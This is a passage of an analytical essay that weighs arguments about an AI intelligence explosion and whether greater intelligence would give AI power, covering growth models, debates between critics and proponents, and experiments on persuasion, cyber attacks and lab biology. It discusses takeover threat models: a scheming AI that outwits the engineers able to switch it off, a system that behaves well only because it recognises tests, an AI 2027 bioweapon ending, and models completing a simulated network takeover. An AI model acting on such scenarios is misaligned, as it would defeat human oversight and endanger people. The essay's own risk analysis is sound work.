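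Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Suppose also that the researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more work than the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so they finish in 29% less time. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes eight and a half and the third takes six.

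If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before. Even with twice as many researchers, the next doubling takes twice as long, so progress keeps slowing.

| *r* | Months for each of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
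| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency eventually becomes infinite for any *r* above 1, and after 41 months if *r* is 2. Something must stop the growth before then, so the equation can describe only a limited period.

The starting speed matters as much as *r*. The table's twelve months for the first doubling is an invented figure. If AI researchers worked fast enough to make that doubling take one month, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long. Even with an *r* of 0.5, efficiency would then double three times in seven months. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, three doublings take almost two years.

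An *r* slightly below 1 would also be enough to make up for a hardware slowdown, because hardware will still grow. Each new chip runs more AI researchers, who improve the software, which lets every chip run still more researchers. If AI does all the research, the equation implies that effective compute eventually grows 1/(1 − *r*) times as fast as hardware. If budgets level off and computing power doubles only every two years, an *r* of 0.5 makes effective compute double every year. At the same rate of hardware growth, an *r* of about 0.86 would keep effective compute growing at today's pace, without an explosion.

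### What is *r*?

We can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be threefold a year, which makes *r* equal to 1. But they list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If research effort triples each year, *r* could be from 0.4 to 2.1.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden reach a similar range in a paper for Forethought, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their central estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guess there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A commenter on LessWrong worried that readers would mistake the paper's formal presentation for evidence,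 when its inputs are crude guesses. That worry seems right about the percentages. The estimate of *r* is useful mainly because its range includes values both below and above 1.

All these calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research that a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.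 An intelligence explosion needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 on capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Nobody outside the companies can measure the rate of efficiency growth well, and published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

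The figure for capability is uncertain. It comes from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli converts it into a share of research tasks by assuming that longer tasks get rarer in a regular way. But deciding which question is worth studying has no standard completion time, so a growing horizon may overstate how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

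### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Bostrom once described a model in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and approaches infinity at eighteen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes claims of this kind, in which AI's general intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He grants that AI may reach roughly human level but gives five reasons to doubt that it will grow this way.

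He first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires extraordinary evidence, and a past trend isn't enough. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, based on a period of accelerating growth, predicted that the population would reach infinity in 2026. This is a good reply to anyone who predicts infinite intelligence. But it takes much less evidence to support the claim that AI research might run several times faster for a few years, or that there is a 10% chance of something bigger.

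Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find, whoever is looking.

The growth equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and progress can accelerate in spite of it. In Thorstad's own example, the capacity of computer chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, which is an *r* of about 5. At that rate, progress would have accelerated if chips had been able to design chips.

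Thorstad uses the same figures against Bostrom, who had assumed that chips improved with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort grew, but wrong that progress got harder in the sense Bostrom's model uses. The model depends on the effort needed for each extra *unit* of capacity, which by these figures fell more than a hundred-thousandfold, even as the effort for each *doubling* rose. Thorstad's other objection, that doubling a chip's capacity doesn't make a computer twice as intelligent, still stands.

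A third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Research at that speed would still produce a decade's progress in a year. The ceiling on the speedup also depends on how far people can rearrange the work around the slow part. With the value Tadepalli uses for this, automating 90% of research tasks and leaving the other 10% to people raises the ceiling to about 370 times. That figure assumes unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks, which a company with a fixed number of chips doesn't have.

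Fourthly, growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. This is a strong argument against an explosion that needs better hardware, but a software explosion uses existing chips. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 does as much calculation as a brain, so the hardware leaves room for much better software, up to some limit that nobody knows.

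Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The evidence from games depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with each 400-point gain multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now such a measure. Whether it measures intelligence is debatable, but the loop can continue without intelligence doubling, as long as AI keeps producing more research.

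Thorstad makes a good case against the idea of a machine becoming godlike in a few months. His arguments are weaker against the smaller acceleration that Davidson and Houlden describe, but he does point to one bottleneck that software alone may not remove.

### Do the researchers need more chips?

Testing an idea about training takes compute, because a researcher has to train models with and without it. If a company multiplies its researchers by a hundred and keeps the same chips, each has a hundredth as much compute for experiments as before. The researchers might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones, or they might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

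Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either limits the result. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, an explosion needs only an *r* above 1. If it is below 1, ideas must get easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves. They find that implausible.

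One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have bought much more compute per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises sixfold when pay doubles relative to the price of compute.

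But the experiments also had to get larger, because a company learns about its best model only from experiments that are fairly large compared with it, and the best models were growing very fast. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the price of an experiment had risen faster than researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

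So the same 27 data points, one for each company in each year, support an explosion on one reading and rule it out on the other. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity wouldn't change, but if the true ratio shifted over the decade, the estimate could be badly distorted.

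The answer depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI researchers learn to predict the behaviour of a large model from tests on ever smaller ones, they can run more and more experiments on the same chips. Gundlach and colleagues' findings are evidence against this, since the biggest improvements they studied helped large models much more than small ones. In that case a small test could miss the best ideas, and a company that found them might not have enough compute to benefit from them. Tadepalli's simulations leave out both problems, so anyone who takes these problems seriously should put the chance of an explosion below 49%.

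Better models could also bring in more revenue, which would pay for the compute and data to train still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model and expect it to work more slowly, because it requires building factories and power stations.

### How much of the research does AI do now?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is the company's own, based on ratings by its own models, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

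The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the level, but six months is a short period to extrapolate from.

Algorithms now get about three times more efficient each year. If AI permanently doubled the speed of that progress, they would get about nine times more efficient each year. Effective compute would then grow 12.6-fold a year, about the same as now, even if chip budgets levelled off and computing power grew only 1.4-fold a year.

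Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It compared Claude's decisions with people's at points in real research, and says that its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. The companies reported all these figures themselves, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. The hundredfold rise is also hard to interpret without knowing how small the share was at the start.

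Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to check whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

- *r*, which they take to be 1;
- the rise in capability when algorithms improve, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency;
- the rise in research effort for each extra point on the index.

The product has to exceed 1, so each point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

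The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and their models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. That works out at 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at only 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

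The threshold depends on *r*, which makes this result less reassuring. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%. A gain of 9% a point would then be enough, but a twofold gain in productivity, which is 4% a point, would not. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

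There is less evidence from outside the companies, and it gives more reason for doubt. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show how a company could automate most of its programming while its research speeds up much less.

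If AI stays better at engineering than at choosing questions, the loop of AI improving AI may produce short bursts of progress. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast, however many AI engineers work on it. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms, where a program can check the answer, but slowly elsewhere. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. A narrow acceleration could still lead to a broad one if the narrow systems discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

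Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be reasonable, because AI might build its successor unaided but take as long as people would have.

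### Does the case for existential risk need an explosion?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the whole case for existential risk depends on an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and then to lethal misalignment. He finds no example of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea. Every attempt at self-improvement that he knows of levelled off after a cycle or two, and people, not models, came up with every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that the danger is speculative and that focusing on it distracts from surveillance, job losses and the power of a few companies.

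Some of his evidence can't support this conclusion. His graph of AI's error falls smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated it from the growth of training compute and a scaling law, so it would look the same even if better algorithms had sped up progress. He also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose about fivefold. But no model can score above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit.

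El Louadi's argument about costs is stronger. If AI were already driving its own progress, each improvement should need less money and fewer people, but companies were using more of both. That was good evidence that no intelligence explosion had begun by November 2025. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do most of the research, because until then AI has hardly been driving its own progress.

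The case for existential risk can hold without an intelligence explosion. Of the two works El Louadi criticises, *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, but the main claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't, since human researchers might build a superintelligence slowly. Thorstad, who doubts the explosion as much as El Louadi does, names Carlsmith's report as an argument that doesn't require one, so El Louadi could be right about the first link without undermining Carlsmith's estimate.

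Slower progress would give people more time to respond. Suppose a government needs two years to recognise a danger and pass a law. If software efficiency doubles every twelve months, AI systems will be four times as efficient when the law takes effect. If it doubles every three months, they will be 256 times as efficient, and the law may deal with systems that no longer matter. Slower progress also gives developers more chances to find faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. It makes it harder for one project to pull far ahead, whereas in an intelligence explosion a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage.

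More time helps only if people see the warnings and act on them. The break-in at Hugging Face was an obvious warning, but a system that behaves well because it expects to be tested gives no warning. If it can recognise the tests, another decade of them might only make people more confident in it. A slower pace also doesn't prevent the gradual loss of control that Grace describes. Several competing developers may find it harder to stop than a single leader would, because each can expect the others to carry on.

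Thorstad argues that rejecting the intelligence explosion leaves supporters of the existential risk case with more to prove, though he doesn't claim that humanity is therefore safe. Supporters have to explain why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a richer and better-informed generation, and how AI could come to dominate the world when rivals and governments have time to respond. They also have to show that systems without overwhelming intelligence could destroy humanity. Thorstad points out that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.

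## Does more intelligence bring more power?

Even if AI research produces a system far more intelligent than any person, with or without an intelligence explosion, the argument for existential risk still depends on that intelligence bringing power. Some critics think "far more intelligent" is too vague to base a forecast on. Others accept the phrase but doubt that extra intelligence achieves much when experiments are slow, events are unpredictable and people don't cooperate.

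### Is intelligence one quantity?

In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about existential risk from AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous. He argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power, and extrapolate it from animals to dull people, clever people and AI until they reach a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

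Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that if GPT-9 is more intelligent than GPT-6 in the same sense, AI will pass people at some point, and that nobody has given a good reason why it should level off just before then. He added that Pinker has doubted further progress since about 2019 and has repeatedly been wrong. Pinker accepts part of this, admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which summarises a report in The Decoder.

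Alexander also has statistical evidence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. Researchers have found similar factors in rats and across primate species. For AI, he cites a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who compared the scores of about a hundred language models on standard tests. They looked for the single weighted average of the scores that best captures how the models differ, and found that it accounts for about 80% of the variance. (Alexander says 80% on any benchmark, but the figure is for the whole set of tests.)

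A factor that explains 80% of the variance is strong, but it doesn't predict everything. If we predict a model's test scores from the factor alone, our typical error is √0.2, or about 45%, of what it would be if we knew nothing about the model, so a model can still be unexpectedly good at programming or bad at visual puzzles.

The factor may also be weaker evidence about the nature of intelligence than it seems. Among children aged two to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both grow with age, and a statistician could extract a strong common factor from them. Similarly, language models differ enormously in how much compute and text went into them, and more of either improves nearly every score. But Alexander can accept this explanation, because if more training improves everything at once, we should expect the next model to be better at everything, whether or not the scores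 reflect a single underlying ability.

In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, an email exchange with Pinker, the political commentator Richard Hanania suggested another way *g* might mislead. He wondered whether years of defending *g* against bad objections had primed people to see intelligence as a single scale that covers species and machines. The worry is reasonable, because what explains differences within a group doesn't necessarily explain differences between groups. Height helps explain why some basketball players score more than others, but not why people play basketball and giraffes don't.

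*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a post on the blog Notes from the Circus, makes a stricter objection about measurement, which is that people extrapolate along a line without showing that equal steps on it are equal amounts of anything. It criticizes, among others, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources put into it, and that the value of each further step rises faster than exponentially.

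This matters less to Alexander than to Altman, because "more intelligent than any person" needs only a ranking. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and the ranking is useful even though the gap in hardness between ninth and tenth place is far larger than the gap between eighth and ninth. Alexander makes a similar point with *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. It argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

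A claim about returns to intelligence needs units, and the same results can look like rapid or diminishing returns depending on the scale, as with chess ratings. To avoid arguing about units, we can ask what a better system achieves in the world that a worse one with the same equipment doesn't.

The evidence for a common factor doesn't show whether more intelligence brings more power. A common factor summarises results from a set of tests, and in most of them nobody was trying to stop the model. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* criticises Bostrom's comparison between our position under superintelligent machines and the gorillas' position under us. The comparison conveys helplessness, but it doesn't explain what the machine could accomplish or how that would give it power over people who oppose it. So although Alexander has the better argument about whether AI can become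 more intelligent than we are, Pinker can accept it without conceding that such an AI could defeat us.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Hanania argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that intelligence has diminishing returns for two opposite reasons. Some problems need only a little intelligence, and a genius understands 5 × 5 = 25 no better than a person of ordinary intelligence. Others are so hard that intelligence barely helps. Someone with an IQ of 120 will have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80 about how America could bring democracy to China, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 adds anything. He thinks most problems are one or the other, and that people overrate intelligence because they are obsessed with the narrow range of things that only some people can do.

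He says his confidence is low and calls himself a novice on AI. The weak point of his argument is that it counts problems. The number that are too easy or too hard doesn't matter if the narrow band between them includes designing weapons and breaking into computers. The band also changes over time. Destroying a city with one bomb was impossible for everyone in 1900 but possible for one government by 1945. That took about 130,000 workers and several enormous factories as well as brilliant physicists, so the example supports both sides.

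Hanania's more specific argument is that a program can't practise taking over the world as easily as it can practise chess. It can master chess by playing against itself because the simulation and the game are the same thing. To practise a takeover, it needs a model of the world, and it can't test that model properly without the control it is trying to get. The model would also have to be very complicated. Hanania illustrates this with a party, where three guests form three pairs but six guests form fifteen. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of guests, which is manageable for a computer, but the number of possible groups doubles with each new guest and reaches about a million at twenty.

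The research group AI Impacts has a more exact version of this objection. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger argues from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every time step, then after *t* steps it is

initial error × 2ᵗ.

A forecast becomes useless once its error is as large as the thing we are trying to predict. If the error doubles at each step, measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately lets us predict only about ten steps further, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A millionfold improvement gains about twenty steps. In a system without chaos, where errors grow by a fixed amount each step, a thousandfold improvement would let us predict a thousand times further ahead.

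Heninger gives the example of a pinball machine, where he calculates that each bounce off a round bumper multiplies an error in the ball's position by about five. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to a few centimetres, as large as the bumper. No intelligence can predict the thirteenth bounce, because nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom.

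Nobody knows how much of politics or war is as unpredictable as pinball. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, computer scientists then at Harvard, argue that long-range strategy is unpredictable enough that the advantage from processing more information shrinks as plans get longer. In their view, a better system finds a bug in a program noticeably faster, but over ten years, luck and other people's reactions far outweigh the difference between a very good strategist and a superb one.

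Research on company bosses suggests that, beyond a certain point, being more intelligent does little to put someone in charge. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched Swedish business records with the tests that more than a million men took at about eighteen for military service. The men who went on to run large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors. For each of them, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of intelligence, personality and height. However, the study covers only differences among humans, and larger differences can matter much more, since a chimpanzee could not run a company at all.

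Barak and Edelman also argue that a scheming AI would face generals and governments with AI tools of their own, trained on short tasks such as analysing data or finding the flaw in a plan. They think such tools would give people most of the benefit of advanced AI without creating systems that have long-term goals. This is a powerful argument if the tools are trustworthy. But if they have the wrong goals, or favour the scheming AI over its opponents, people are worse off for relying on them. The argument therefore depends on an assumption about alignment that it seemed not to need.

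### What intelligence has to work through

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the discussion should be about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than "intelligence." People today have nearly the same brains as people 50,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, AI is another tool that increases human power, and an AI system has only the power that people give it or fail to keep from it.

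They also made a prediction that we can partly test. They doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even where AI can do better, limits on how fast it can be developed and adopted will hold it back. Inventing a method is fast, but turning it into a product, persuading organisations to use it and rearranging work around it are slow. Factories needed decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In medicine or driving, developers can't let a system learn by making fatal mistakes.

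Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts many of these limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows the language of economics and asks about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning what one more unit of it adds when other inputs stay the same. He lists what can hold back even a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner:

- Cells divide, animals grow and machines run at their own speed, so experiments take time.
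- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and public distrust prevent people from using what already works.
- The laws of physics forbid some things altogether.

Amodei still expects AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He thinks most of the limits, except those set by physics, loosen with time, since an intelligent system can design quicker experiments, invent better instruments to collect data, or find a treatment that needs fewer approvals. A tenfold acceleration would be extraordinary, but it falls far short of the instant mastery of nature that some stories about superintelligence assume.

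His list concerns AI that works with people towards shared goals. An AI working against people might face fewer of these limits, because it wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval. But it would also lose the help of everyone who noticed what it was doing.

### Winning without predicting everything

In a conflict, an AI would need to outdo its opponents, who also can't predict the thirteenth bounce. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, Allied forecasters saw that a gap in the storms was coming. German forecasters had lost most of their weather reports from the Atlantic and missed it, and several senior commanders were away from their posts when the invasion began. Neither side could have predicted the weather a month ahead. Seeing one day further was enough to matter. (The Allied advantage came mostly from having more weather stations, which supports Pinker's point about observation.)

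Small advantages also add up over many contests. If an AI has a 52% chance of winning each of a thousand equal bets against the market, or disputes against a rival company, the chance that it wins more than half of them is about 89%. This is a good model of how an AI might gradually get rich, but it fits a coup poorly. Plotters usually get one attempt, so the same advantage would raise their chance of success by only two percentage points.

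Steering a system is also easier than forecasting it, because anyone who can watch the system and keep correcting it needs to predict only as far as the next correction. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in twelve bounces, but can catch it on a flipper and aim again. In a chaotic system, tiny corrections can even have large effects. NASA used this in the 1980s to send an ageing satellite to a comet with very little fuel, making small course changes near the Earth and Moon that grew into large ones later.

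Hanania anticipates this reply. He imagines an AI that has no master plan and outwits each opponent in turn, starting with the engineers who could switch it off. After each success it faces a stronger opponent, first a company, then a state, then the world. The longer this takes, the more time people have to respond, perhaps by building other AI systems to fight it. He concludes that a sensible AI might see how poor its chances are and settle for making paperclips efficiently. If so, it would hold back only while its chances stayed poor.

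Destruction takes less foresight than control. One reader of Hanania's essay replied that an AI could engineer a deadly disease and subdue humanity by brute force instead of manipulation. *AI 2027* has an ending of this kind, in which the AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker (2026) quotes this ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* as an example of what he finds hard to believe.

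An AI could carry out such a plan without being able to forecast GDP or understand Chinese politics. But it would need laboratories, drones and people or machines to operate them, and in the scenario it gets these because people have let it build factories across the world. Killing everyone is also much harder than killing most people. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, more than the population of Britain. Destruction on that scale may be easier than ruling the world, but it still requires physical resources as well as intelligence.

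### Why do people rule over gorillas?

The comparison with animals is still some evidence that intelligence brings power. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide, which is hard to explain without intelligence.

Part of the answer is culture. In a 2007 study in *Science*, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68% on problems about space, quantities and causes. On problems that involved learning from others or understanding what they wanted, the children scored 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. This suggests that people are set apart, at least at that age, by how well they learn from one another.

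In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that shared knowledge explains much of what we credit to intelligence. The explorers Burke and Wills starved to death in 1861 in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They were intelligent and ate the same plant as the local people, but didn't know how to prepare it safely. This evidence suggests that people dominate gorillas because of knowledge and tools built up over thousands of generations, and that a brilliant person without them would soon die.

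This weakens the simplest form of the comparison, in which a higher intellect automatically rules a lower one. But it is less comforting about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because a language model, unlike Burke and Wills, starts with what it has learned from the written record of that knowledge. It lacks the tools and the unwritten skills, such as how to keep a cell culture alive.

People's record against other animals is mixed too. We drove many large, slow-breeding species to extinction, often without meaning to, but centuries of effort haven't rid our cities of rats. Rats have survived mostly because they breed faster and hide more easily, and people are more like gorillas than rats in both respects. Unlike gorillas, though, people might be able to read an AI's plans, form an alliance against it or cut off its electricity.

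*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor on speed limits. It argues that adoption has already been quick, since doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. It also argues that some of the limits come from current learning methods, and that a system that learned as much from each trial as a person does would need far fewer slow and expensive trials.

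The reply is right that an average over the whole economy is the wrong measure. A hospital may take ten years to adopt an AI system, but a dangerous AI might need only one company to give it access to powerful computers, and AI companies adopt their own products first. The reply is less convincing about the physical world. An AI that learns twice as much from each experiment needs half as many, but an experiment on cells that divide once a day still has to wait for them to divide.

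### Four tests

Both sides have argued mostly from analogies, and recent experiments allow a more direct check. They cover persuasion, computer attacks, laboratory biology and software.

**Persuasion.** *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and elsewhere, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected trained people to be near the limit of persuasive ability, but these results show room above them, at least on these tasks.

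They predicted that AI wouldn't be much better at persuading people to act *against their own interests*. Whether this result refutes that prediction depends on whether giving to a charity counts, since it costs money but donors may be glad they did it. A guard persuaded to hand over the keys would more clearly be acting against their own interests, and the guard may have orders not to listen.

Earlier experiments by Hackenburg's group suggest that general intelligence isn't the main source of the advantage. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper on single political messages, the group tested 24 language models on about 26,000 Americans. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the small difference came mostly from larger models staying coherent and on topic. Hanania would expect this pattern from a problem that is too easy.

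*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) studied conversations between nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models on 707 political issues. Making a model ten times larger moved opinions by about 1.6 extra percentage points. Training a model to persuade could raise its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use many facts and pieces of evidence also made it much more persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So a developer who wanted a persuasive AI would gain more by training it to persuade than by making it more intelligent in general.

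The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Giving a model ten times as many tokens increased the number of steps it completed by up to 59%, so a better model helped much more than a longer attempt by the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

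Modest improvements can have large effects on long tasks because the chances of success at each step multiply. In a rough model, every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% makes completed attacks 21 times as common. It looks like diminishing returns only if we measure single steps, because the attacker was already succeeding at nearly every one. Hanania treats long chains of steps as an obstacle to an ambitious AI, and they are, but a small gain in reliability also improves the chance of completing a long chain more than the chance of completing any single step.

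The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test shows what a model can do to a weak, unguarded target. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can get into a real company's systems too, but people discovered it and responded, and the agents didn't gain lasting control of anything.

**Laboratory biology.** The next test is especially relevant because *AI 2027* features biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

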